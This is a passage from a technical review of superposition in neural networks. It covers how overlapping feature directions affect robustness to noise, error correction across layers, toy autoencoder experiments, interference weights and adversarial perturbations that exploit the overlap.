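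Overlap therefore uses up part of the safety margin before any damage occurs. In a code without overlap, added noise of relative size r gives each readout a standard deviation of 0.125r. In the overlapping code, the standard deviation is already 0.125 before any noise is added, which a code without overlap reaches only at r = 1, where the noise is as large as the activation. But overlap also lets the layer store sixteen times as many features.

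Spreading features across neurons protects against the loss of particular neurons, because no feature depends heavily on any of them. It makes no difference against noise that is equally strong in all directions, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of such noise. Under that noise, a code with one neuron per feature makes the same number of errors as a rotated version of it.

The comparison also shows why a smooth accuracy curve is weak evidence about how a layer stores information. Averaged over many features, the readout of an active feature falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 in all three codes as more coordinates are removed. But with half the coordinates removed, the readouts of individual features are all either 0 or 1 in the one-neuron code, while they cluster around 0.5 in the other two. The average therefore can't distinguish the three codes. Measuring individual features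 can show whether each one is spread across coordinates, but not whether their directions overlap.

### Where failure should be sudden

A task that depends on many readouts can fail abruptly even if each readout worsens gradually. Suppose a computation succeeds only if all 65,536 readouts fall on the correct side of the threshold. Li and colleagues give a formula for a good threshold, which lies somewhat above 0.5. If the threshold is reset with this formula for each noise level, the computation succeeds with a probability of about 90% at r = 0, 62% at r = 0.5 and 0.2% at r = 1. At r = 1, only about six readouts are wrong on average.

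Li and colleagues show that this transition becomes sharper in larger layers. In simulations with 1,024 active features, they tested layers that compute AND, OR and majority functions of the stored features. The probability that all outputs were correct was at most 3.8% when the width was 10% below a predicted critical value, and between 83% and 98% when it was 20% above. Added noise has the same effect on the readouts as dividing the width by 1 + r², so noise with r of about 0.6 should have the same effect as reducing the width from 20% above the critical value to 10% below it.

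Better readouts can also fail more suddenly. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the few active features that jointly explain an activation, doesn't suffer from ordinary interference until it has too few coordinates, and then it stops working. As Li and colleagues report, Donoho and Tanner (2009) showed that about 2k·ln(d/k) coordinates are enough to recover a typical set of nonnegative values exactly, if there is no noise. That is about 890 in the running example, so the layer could lose about 78% of its coordinates before exact recovery failed. These figures are rough because the formula describes the limit of very large layers. A simple threshold readout degrades earlier and more gradually, and would already show about 2,000 false activations at that point.

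Associative memories can also collapse because of feedback. A Hopfield network is a set of N units, each +1 or −1, that stores whole patterns in the connections between them. When the network starts from a partly wrong pattern, each unit repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input until the network settles, ideally on the stored original. If the network stores P random patterns, the correct one contributes 1 to a unit's input and the others contribute interference with a standard deviation of about √(P/N). Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated in 1985 that recall breaks down when P/N reaches about 0.14.

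The interference at that point has a standard deviation of only 0.37, so a network that starts from a perfect copy of a pattern would get fewer than one unit in 200 wrong in its first update. But each wrong unit adds to the errors in the inputs of all the others. The network still settles close to the pattern if it is below the limit, but above it, errors cause further errors and the network drifts away. Removing a fraction of the connections can push a network over this limit because it weakens the signal more than the interference. A memory with 0.10 patterns per unit should therefore fail after losing roughly 30% of its connections.

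Without feedback, accuracy usually declines gradually as the load increases. *Superposed Inference for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) reports an example from hyperdimensional computing, which represents data as very long vectors. Accuracy fell progressively as the number of queries sharing one 10,000-dimensional vector rose from two to ten. Increasing the load and corrupting a vector both reduce the ratio of signal to interference, though they are not the same.

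### Why computing with overlapping features is harder

A transformer also has to combine features over dozens of layers, so an error in one layer can become an input to the next. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues study this problem in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), building on their layer that computes pairwise ANDs.

The obvious way to compute the AND of two features is with a neuron that outputs ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. This takes one neuron for each pair, or about 2.1 billion for 65,536 features. Hänni and colleagues use far fewer by averaging over randomly connected neurons, each of which subtracts 1 from the sum of its inputs.

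As an example, take 4,096 neurons, each with a 1 in 16 chance of being connected to any given feature, and let four features be active. French and dog then have about 16 neurons in common. The average readout depends on which of the two are active:

- **Both active.** Each shared neuron outputs 1 plus the number of other active features connected to it. There are two other active features, so the average is 1 + 2/16 = 1.13.
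- **Only French active.** The French input cancels the subtraction, and any of the three other active features connected to the neuron adds 1. The average is 3/16 = 0.19 instead of 0.
- **Neither active.** A shared neuron responds only if at least two of the four active features are connected to it, and the average is 0.02.

A threshold between 0.19 and 1.13 would usually give the correct answer, so 4,096 neurons can represent billions of ANDs if few features are active. With 64 active features, the same design fails. If the connection probability is lowered to 1 in 64, each pair shares one neuron on average. With only French active, the readout is still 63/64, almost the same as for a true AND.

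Computing directly from a stored activation also requires more width than reading single features. Li and colleagues consider computing the AND of each pair of features with a separate output unit, which adds the two features' readouts and applies a threshold between 1 and 2. For the running example, their formulas predict that reading all single features becomes completely successful at a width of about 2,600, and computing all pairwise ANDs at about 7,200. A width of 4,096 is therefore enough for the first task but too small for the second.

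Errors in pairwise outputs also come in bursts, because one unusually high readout for French can spoil thousands of ANDs that include French. In an extreme case that Li and colleagues simulated, none of the 4,096 trials produced an error, although the expected number of errors per trial was about 3 × 10¹⁹. The expected number is so high because extremely rare trials have enormous numbers of errors. The mean error count can therefore be very different from the count on a typical input.

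Errors can also grow from layer to layer. If both inputs to an AND are too high by 0.01, then ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is too high by 0.02. If each later layer combines two such outputs in the same way, the error doubles each time and reaches 0.64 after six layers, enough to confuse 0 with 1. This is a pessimistic case, because errors of opposite sign would partly cancel, but Hänni and colleagues note that without correction the error could grow exponentially with depth. A network that computes in superposition over many layers therefore needs some way to remove small errors before they build up.

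Hänni and colleagues require every feature's readout to stay within a fixed error of 0 or 1. This is stricter than the requirement for a linear probe, which can work with any gap, however small, between its scores for inputs with and without the feature. They argue that if the gap can be arbitrarily small, the next layer may be unable to combine two such features. Corruption could therefore leave a feature easy for a probe to detect and still push its readout outside the range that later layers can use.

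### Correction between layers

The simplest correction is a ReLU. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) describes it as an error-correction mechanism in a model whose features are never negative. On its own, a ReLU removes only the negative half of the interference. In the running example, about 33,000 inactive features would still have positive readouts, averaging 0.1. A negative bias would remove more of these readouts but would also reduce those of active features.

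Hänni and colleagues construct a correction layer that takes an activation with small errors and returns a cleaner activation of the same width. It works in three steps:

1. Read every feature with an inner product, which gives its value plus some error.
2. Add each readout, with random signs, into a small random set of neurons.
3. Round each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

The rounding uses a staircase built from ReLUs. Between 0 and 1, for example, the function is

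3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)).

The layer applies a function to each neuron's value x that is 0 for x up to 1/3, rises to 1 at x = 2/3, and then stays at 1. If a neuron should hold 1 but holds 1.2, the function returns it to exactly 1. This removes the error inherited from earlier layers, provided that no neuron is off by more than 1/3. Each feature gets a new direction, given by its set of neurons and their signs. These directions also overlap, so the output still has ordinary interference.

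Hänni and colleagues prove that a network of width m can carry out logical computations on about m^1.5 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors, by alternating AND layers with correction layers. The number of layers can be any fixed power of the number of features, d. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the exponent of 1.5 to the error that the correction step can tolerate. When k features are active, each neuron in the correction layer adds up errors from about d/√(mk) features, and each error is typically about √(k/m). Because the signs are random, the total grows with the square root of the number of terms. For fixed k, it stays below a constant only if d is at most of order m^1.5.

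The result applies to very wide layers with few active features. In the running example, each neuron would add up the errors of 128 features, so the total error would have a standard deviation of 0.125 × √128 ≈ 1.4. This is about four times the limit of 1/3, so most neurons would be wrong after rounding. The construction proves that correction is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that a language model could use this method.

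Researchers disagree about whether training leads even small networks to compute in superposition. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Bhagat and colleagues later argued that the network mostly exploited a mixing term in the task. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a different solution when the training loss uses the fourth power of each error, which penalises large errors especially heavily. In this solution, each feature has its own pattern over several neurons, and the network outputs active features at about 0.81 of their correct value. The paper explains this shrinkage as a response to interference, since weaker outputs leak less into the far more numerous inactive features. The shrinkage adds a small error to active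 features but reduces larger errors elsewhere, much as a higher threshold would.

### A plateau followed by a break

Unlike a single linear readout, a network that corrects small errors should barely change its output when a perturbation is small, because later layers remove the perturbation. Once the perturbation is too large for those layers to correct, the output should change quickly. The staircase function shows both effects. It removes a change of 0.3 in a neuron that holds 0, but between 1/3 and 2/3 it has a slope of 3 and amplifies any further change. Applying the staircase twice gives an output of 0 up to 4/9 and then a slope of 9. Over many layers, the response approaches a single step at 1/2.

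Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) explain in *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2* why the length of this plateau should depend on the direction of the perturbation. A random perturbation spreads thinly over very many features, so the change to each feature can stay below the correction threshold. A perturbation towards the activation of another real text concentrates on the features that differ between the two texts, so it should cross the threshold sooner.

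In the running example, suppose that later layers remove any change in a feature's readout smaller than 1/3, and ignore the interference already present. A perturbation along one feature's direction then reaches this threshold at a length of 0.33. A perturbation towards another activation with 64 different active features divides its effect among 128 features and reaches the threshold at a length of about 3.8. In a random direction, the first of the 65,536 features crosses the threshold at a length of about 5, while the activation has length 8. By a length of 8, about 500 features have crossed it. The plateau therefore ends quite abruptly even though the perturbation targets no single feature.

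Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turn this into a more specific prediction. They model the size of the network's response as a function of

Σ cᵢ |⟨wᵢ, v⟩|ᵖ,

where v is the perturbation, cᵢ is the network's sensitivity to feature i, and the exponent p determines how strongly the response favours perturbations concentrated on a single feature. Consider two equally sensitive features at right angles. An even mixture of length L has an inner product of L/√2 with each direction. If p = 2, the squares add up to L², so the mixture has the same effect as a perturbation of length L along one feature. If p = 4, the total is only L⁴/2, and the mixture must be 19% longer to have the same effect.

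Correction in superposition requires p to be greater than 2. To preserve features while suppressing interference, a network must be more sensitive to each of the d feature directions than to their mixtures. With p = 2, the sum is a quadratic form, described by an m × m matrix with at most m nonzero eigenvalues, and such a matrix cannot produce this difference in sensitivity when d is greater than m.

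Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the method on a small denoising network devised by Vaintrob. Each input had exactly two active features plus random noise, and the network had 1,024 neurons and four, eight or sixteen times as many features to clean up. Along the true feature directions, the fitted exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest for the network with the most features per neuron. It fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the features. The measurement can therefore detect correction that favours feature directions in a network known to have it. The network had only two layers and an unusual activation function, so they put little weight on the exact values.

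A plateau in another network would not by itself show that the network corrects interference between overlapping features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that training might make networks robust to small changes for other reasons. Real activations might also lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the layer, and later layers might move nearby points back towards it. Either mechanism could produce a plateau without the network storing more features than it has dimensions.

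## Small trained networks whose features are known

The running example used random feature directions. Training might arrange the directions differently or leave some features out, and very small networks with known features can show which happens.

### The ReLU autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. Each number in the input is one feature. It is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network works in two steps:

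1. It adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, to get an activation h with m numbers. These directions are the columns of a weight matrix that the network learns.
2. It estimates each feature as ReLU(⟨wᵢ, h⟩ + bᵢ), which is the inner product of h with the feature's own direction, plus a learned bias, with negative results set to zero.

Training minimises the squared error of the estimates, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ. The loss has no term for directions or overlap, so any overlap appears only because it reduces this error.

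The best-known experiment has five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions.

| Sparsity | Inputs with two or more active features | Directions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | The two most important features at right angles, the other three missing |
| 80% | 26% | The four most important features in two opposite pairs, the fifth missing |
| 90% | 8% | All five features in a pentagon |

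Larger networks behaved in much the same way. One network had five dimensions for 20 features, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. As sparsity rose, the less important features began to share dimensions first, and the most important ones did so later. A version of the network without the ReLU always stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest.

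The ReLU accounts for the difference because it removes negative interference, as in the earlier cases of two and three features. In the linear network, an active feature causes an error in every feature whose direction overlaps its own, and the squared error adds to the loss whether the overlap is positive or negative.

In a pentagon, each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two directions. If one feature is active with a value of 1, the ReLU removes the two negative readouts and leaves an error of 0.31 on each neighbour. The squared error is 2 × 0.31² = 0.19, whichever feature is active. Two opposite pairs would represent four of the features with no error and miss the fifth, for a squared error of 1 on that feature and an average of 0.20, so the two arrangements are almost equally good when the features are equally important. Training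 lowers the pentagon's error by making the biases slightly negative, which cuts off some of the positive interference, and by lengthening the directions to compensate.

### Why storage switches abruptly

The smallest case shows how a network comes to store a feature or drop it. Elhage and colleagues gave two features a single dimension. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second an importance I of at most 1, and let each be active with probability p. The network can store only the first feature or store both in opposite directions. (Storing only the second is never better.)

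- **Only the first.** The best estimate of the second feature is its average, so the loss is I times its variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4).
- **Both.** The estimates are wrong only when both features are active, and each is then too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

Storing both is better if p is below 2I/(1 + 2.5I). For equally important features, this threshold is 0.57, which is higher than the 1/3 for the on-off features considered earlier because two features with different values no longer cancel completely. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is 0.16.

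At the threshold, the two losses are equal, so the lowest achievable loss changes continuously, but the best direction for the second feature jumps from length 0 to length 1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, meaning only that the change is discontinuous, not that it meets the stricter definition from physics. They trained ten networks at each of many settings, with relative importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01, and the results closely resembled the theoretical diagram.

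A similar jump occurs in the pentagon. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and made one of them rarer. The other four directions moved gradually towards the rare feature's direction until that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Beyond that point, the best solution arranged the other four features in two opposite pairs and left the rare one out. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result.

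Each point in the phase diagram is a separate network trained on data with a different sparsity, so these jumps don't imply that a trained network fails abruptly when damaged. If a trained network stores two features in opposite directions, adding noise ε to its single activation coordinate changes each estimate by at most ε. Its accuracy therefore falls gradually as noise increases, even though it may have acquired the second feature through a sudden change in the best solution.

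### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. They define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ⟨ŵᵢ, wⱼ⟩²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator is the squared length of the feature's direction, and the denominator adds up how strongly all the features project onto it. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature that the network has dropped has 0. The regular arrangements come out as follows, for directions of length 1.

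| Arrangement | Sum in the denominator | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 1 + 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 1 + 2 × 0.25 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 1 + 3 × 0.11 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 1 + 2 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.65 | 2/5 |

In each case, the features' dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions used. For example, five features with a dimensionality of 2/5 each add up to two. Random directions come close to this too. In the running example, they would give each feature a dimensionality of about 1/17, compared with the 1/16 needed for 65,536 features to add up to 4,096 dimensions.

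To see which arrangements training tends to produce, Elhage and colleagues used networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied the sparsity. The features' dimensionalities clustered at the values in the table and at 3/8, which corresponds to eight features in three dimensions. The average dimensionality stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity because the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored.

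In many of the networks, the features formed small, separate groups. Five features in three dimensions, for instance, formed a triangle in one plane and a pair along the remaining axis. Features in different groups don't interfere with each other, so several active features are less likely to disturb the same readout. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry might be "too elegant to be true" and that some of it was probably peculiar to their network.

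The small groups also affect what is lost when a neuron is damaged. If a layer's features form opposite pairs, each lying along one neuron, zeroing a neuron erases its two features and leaves the rest untouched. Such a layer stores twice as many features as it has dimensions, but it lacks the protection of spreading each feature over many neurons.

### When the transition is smooth

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found that neither the small groups nor the abrupt switch is inevitable. Their network has to compute a single number, a weighted sum of the squares of all the features, rather than reproduce the features. It has fewer squaring neurons than features. The researchers use "capacity" to mean how much of a dimension each feature receives, which is the same quantity as dimensionality.

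For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩², with the second sum over all i ≠ j.

Here vᵢ is the weight of feature i in the target, and κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. It equals 3 for a normal distribution.

The first term penalises features that the network represents too weakly or too strongly, and the second penalises overlap. At a kurtosis of 3, both terms have a factor of 2, and the loss is the ordinary squared distance between two matrices. The best solution gives the most important features a full dimension each and drops the rest. Below 3, the penalty for overlap is relatively larger, so the solution is the same. Above 3, missing a feature adds more to the loss than some overlap does, and features of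 similar importance share dimensions.

Kurtosis connects this result to sparsity. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. If the active values are normally distributed around zero, the kurtosis is 3/p, which exceeds 3 whenever p is below 1.

With sparse features, the transition is gradual. Suppose a network has six features and three neurons, and p = 0.1, so the kurtosis is 18. If five features have importance 1 and the sixth varies, the formulas in Scherlis and colleagues imply that the network ignores the sixth when its importance is below 0.18 and gives it a full dimension when its importance is above 2.1. Between those values, its share of a dimension rises steadily from 0 to 1. At a kurtosis of 3, the share jumps from 0 to 1 as the importance passes 1. Numerical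 experiments with ReLU and GELU, another common activation function, gave broadly similar results.

The geometry also differed, in that all the features that shared dimensions formed one large group. Each of these features therefore involved many neurons, no matter how the axes were rotated. This arrangement is closer to the random directions in the running example than the pairs and pentagons are. The two networks have different tasks, and Scherlis and colleagues suggest that a network's architecture could also affect how large its groups are.

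### Mixed neurons with room to spare

In all these experiments, features share dimensions because there are more features than dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues also found neurons that represent several features in layers with enough room for every feature. This mixing, which Shi and colleagues discuss under the name incidental polysemanticity, comes from the random initial weights. By chance, two features may begin with their largest weight on the same neuron. If training also favours sparse activations, for example through a penalty on their size, each feature tends to concentrate on the neuron where it started out strongest, so both end up on the same one.

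Such accidents are common even in wide layers, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs of features would share a neuron, even though there are 900 more neurons than features. To avoid nearly all collisions, the number of neurons would have to grow roughly as the square of the number of features.

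*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides further evidence that the starting point of training matters. Initializing the neurons with biases that were negative on average produced about as many single-feature neurons as the best penalty on activations, with a comparable loss on the task. The initial biases affect only which solution training reaches, whereas the penalty changes which solutions have the lowest loss. A neuron in a trained network could therefore mix features only because of where training started.

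### Correlated features

The features in most of these experiments were independent, unlike those of real text. Elhage and colleagues also ran some tests with features that always occurred together and others that never did. The network usually gave opposite directions to features that never occurred together. It put features that always occurred together at right angles if there was room, and in neighbouring directions if there wasn't. With even less room, it merged a correlated pair into a single direction that represented only their sum.

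In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of ReLU autoencoder on Wikipedia passages, so the correlations between features came from real text. Each of 10,000 common words had its own feature, which was 1 if the word appeared anywhere in the passage and 0 otherwise. This encoding left out word order, but the researchers knew every feature and how often any two occurred together.

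Interference can help when features occur together. Suppose that two features always have the same value f, and that both have the direction 0.71 in a single dimension. The activation is then about 1.41f, and the readout of each feature is 0.71 × 1.41f ≈ f, the correct value. Half of this readout is the feature's own signal and half is interference from the other feature. Storing the features separately would take two dimensions and double the total squared length of the directions.

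If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, both readouts are 0.5, so the network underestimates the feature that is present and partly fills in the one that is absent. Deleting a word from the input would therefore weaken its readout without removing it, as long as the words that usually accompany it remained. This resembles graceful degradation, but the information comes from correlations in the text.

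The network showed the same effect with the word "Beatles". When that was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the R² for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames was above 0.5, and in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", interference from the other words improved the estimate. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias usually filtered out their interference and kept the estimate for "Beatles" at zero.

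Correlations between words also affect how the network arranges their directions. In a network with only 200 dimensions, related words such as sports terms formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the larger penalty on longer directions. Storing every word separately at length 1 would give a total squared length of 10,000, while projecting the words onto the 200 directions in which the data varies most gives a total of 200.

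The months of the year formed a circle, because each month occurs most often with its neighbours. A linear readout recovered them with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were at right angles. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. The earlier limit of m/d on the average linear R² doesn't rule it out, since that limit assumes uncorrelated features with equal variance. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout reached an R² of 0.5 for only the 522 most frequent words, and 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

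The number of dimensions can change how a network arranges its features. In a simpler test with twelve features whose correlations ran in a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

A circle can also appear without any correlations or overlap. Networks that learn to add numbers the way hours add on a clock arrange the numbers in a circle, although no pair of numbers occurs together more often than any other. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to two features at right angles, the sine and cosine of an angle, which the calculation requires. When they kept only the directions for these values, accuracy was still 94%, and when they removed those directions, it fell to 3%. The circles of days and months in language models therefore don't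 show by themselves that features share dimensions.

### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

In 2025, Braun and colleagues described a 50-neuron network trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. The network appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons, because its loss was lower than that of a naive solution without superposition, which computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest. The squared error for an ignored input averages 1/6 when that input is active, and half the inputs are ignored, so the naive solution has an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

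Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to the architecture, which slightly mixed the inputs. The network first mapped its 100 inputs to random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carried this vector around the neurons, and the network projected the result onto the same directions to produce its outputs. These directions overlap slightly, typically by about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03, so each output also received a small amount of every other input.

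The neurons could reduce the loss by cancelling this mixing. In effect, their target was ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix of small numbers that contains the mixing. The second term is linear and has nothing to do with computing ReLUs. Several tests indicated that it was responsible for the better loss:

- With M set to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the naive solution.
- With random mixing of adjustable strength, the loss fell as the mixing grew, up to a typical entry of about 0.03.
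- A network trained with mixing went straight back to the naive loss after further training without it.
- The weights of the neurons lay mostly in the 50 directions in which M had its strongest effect.

The explanation is incomplete. Bhagat and colleagues built a solution from M alone, and it beat the naive loss by less than the trained network did. They also used 0.083 for comparison in the tests with mixing, although the best naive solution would have a different loss there. Still, the network failed the test without mixing, which is the most direct one.

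In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who had also worked on the previous study, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. When trained on the usual squared error, the network again learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well. The naive solution had about 28 times the loss of the network trained on the fourth power, or about 26 times if it also output the average of the ignored functions.

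One error of 1 adds as much to the squared loss as four errors of 0.5, and as much to the fourth-power loss as sixteen. The fourth-power loss therefore penalizes ignoring a function completely much more heavily than computing many functions slightly wrong. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similar solutions.

Each input strongly activates five to seven neurons, with weights of about 0.34, and has slightly negative weights to all the others. Between 10 and 12 inputs share each neuron. The output weights approximately reverse the input weights, so the combination of active neurons identifies the input.

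Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by placing the neuron activations for one input on the neurons that belonged to another. Whenever the two inputs had the same number of neurons, the largest output was the second input's. They also built networks by hand from similar codes, using one value for strong connections, one for weak connections and one for the scale of the output. The best of these had 12% more loss than the trained network, while networks built from codes whose overlaps they had not minimised had 67% to 90% more.

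This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, though for a very simple computation and an unusual loss. Language models are trained on how much probability they give to the correct next token, not on the squared error or its fourth power. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether a network with several layers would learn the same kind of solution and also learn to correct errors.

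### Interference weights

Overlap affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Suppose two neighbouring layers each store 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, with a single matrix between them. Each pair of features, one from each layer, has an effective weight, which is how much the first feature contributes to the readout of the second. There are about 4.3 billion effective weights but only 16.8 million matrix entries. Training therefore cannot set the weights all independently, and many will be nonzero only because directions overlap.

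*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights. In the ReLU autoencoder, each feature should influence only its own estimate, so the ideal weights are 1 from a feature to itself and 0 otherwise. The actual weights are the inner products ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. For three directions 120 degrees apart, the weight between two different features is −0.5, all of which is interference.

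Olah and colleagues trained two autoencoders from different random starting points, each representing 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both. The interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other, because each network had arranged its overlaps differently. An earlier comparison of two one-layer language models found a similar pattern in the effective weights from features to output tokens, which suggests that language models have interference weights too.

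Interference weights are harder to separate from useful ones when the useful weights vary in size. In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated target, some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so no size cutoff could separate them. Another method is to delete each weight and measure whether the loss rises. This is practical for 128 features, but a dictionary of 10 million features would have 100 trillion weights to test. Olah and colleagues tried measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect on a feature, and found some of them promising. They describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like a few minutes of discussion at a lab meeting.

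Interference weights make it harder to explain a model through the connections between its features, because many of those connections would have no purpose. The weights still affect the output, and one hypothesis is that they contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error.

### From toy networks to transformers

Experiments with toy networks show that ordinary training can produce overlapping directions if features are sparse and the readout is nonlinear. More specific results may not carry over to transformers, because the toy networks are trained on a different task. Their loss rewards recovering every feature, and the researchers decide how many features there are. A language model is trained only to predict the next token, so its loss doesn't reward preserving properties of the text that don't help with this, and nobody has a complete list of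 the properties that do.

The results also depend on details that researchers cannot easily match to a transformer. For example, correlated features end up at right angles in a toy network with enough dimensions and close together in one with very few, so the theory fits either observation unless researchers know how many features the layer represents relative to its dimensions. Related features tend to cluster in language models, which Prieto and colleagues regard as a sign of helpful interference. But their autoencoder used the same directions for storing and reading features, which a transformer doesn't have to do, and they have no general rule for when a network will use interference or filter it out.

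The 50-neuron network was misinterpreted even though its inputs and targets were known exactly. An overlap of about 0.03 in the residual connection made a mostly linear effect look like computation in superposition, and setting the mixing matrix to zero revealed the mistake. A similar mistake could be harder to find in a language model, where researchers have no such matrix to remove and must first estimate the features from the activations. Toy networks can help check methods for estimating features because the correct answer is known. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim intend to use theirs in this way.

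## Perturbations chosen to exploit the overlap

The earlier error counts assumed that the noise and lost coordinates were unrelated to the feature directions. Someone who knows the directions can do far more damage with a change of the same size. Researchers have found adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to make a network err, for essentially every kind of neural network, and some have proposed superposition as a cause.

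### Random and chosen changes of the same size

In the running example, with 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, take one inactive feature, i, which counts as present if its readout exceeds 0.5. Suppose an attacker can slightly change the values of all the other features, by δⱼ for feature j. The readout of feature i then changes by

Σ δⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, with the sum over all j other than i.

The overlaps are typically about 1/64 and of either sign, so the terms mostly cancel if the changes are random. If each δⱼ is proportional to the overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, every term is positive and they all add up. This is the most harmful choice for a given total size ε = √(Σ δⱼ²), and it changes the readout by

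ε × √(Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²) ≈ ε × √(65,535/4,096) ≈ 4ε.

An attacker can push the readout from 0 to 0.5 with a change of combined size ε = 0.125, which alters a typical feature by about 0.0005. The original values have a combined size of 8, so the attack is less than 2% as large. A random change of the same size typically moves the readout 1/256 as much, because 256 is the square root of the number of features. To match the attack, a random change would need a size of about 32, four times that of the original values. If features cannot be negative and the attacker can only raise inactive ones, about half of those still have a positive overlap with wᵢ, and raising them increases the readout by about 2.8ε.

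Overlap accounts for only part of this difference. The attack adds to the activation a vector slightly longer than 0.5 that points almost exactly along wᵢ. An attacker with direct access to the activation could add 0.5wᵢ, and that would work just as well in a code without overlap. Overlap lets changes to thousands of unrelated features produce the same vector. If all the directions were at right angles, those changes would not affect the readout, and the attacker would have to change feature i itself by 0.5.

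### Vulnerability in the ReLU autoencoder

Elhage and colleagues tested such perturbations on their ReLU autoencoder, limiting them to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient-based search for attacks worked badly because, on very sparse inputs, the ReLUs output zero about 99% of the time and then have no gradient. The team instead calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most harmful one. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, closely tracking the number of features per dimension.

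The calculation above suggests why. If the attacker can also change feature i, the sum of squared overlaps includes the feature's overlap with itself. For directions of length 1, this sum is the reciprocal of the feature's dimensionality, the share of a dimension it has to itself. If we ignore the ReLU, the largest squared error an attack can cause at one readout is therefore proportional to the number of features per dimension. This error is 2.5 times as large for a feature in a pentagon, which has a dimensionality of 2/5, as for a feature with its own dimension.

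More training data would not necessarily help, since superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. Elhage and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds adversarially perturbed inputs to the training data. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations with a norm 80% as large as the input's. They hesitated to speculate about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

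### A classifier with known directions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification instead of reconstruction. Their artificial inputs contain some evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions and scores each class by the inner product of the activation with that class's direction. Because the researchers had set the labelling rule, they could check whether an attack changed the correct answer, and they counted it as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

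To raise the score of class t relative to class s, the best attack changes each input number in proportion to

⟨vᵢ, w_t − w_s⟩,

where vᵢ is the direction that input number i adds to the activation. In the trained networks, vᵢ was close to the direction of the class that the number was evidence for.

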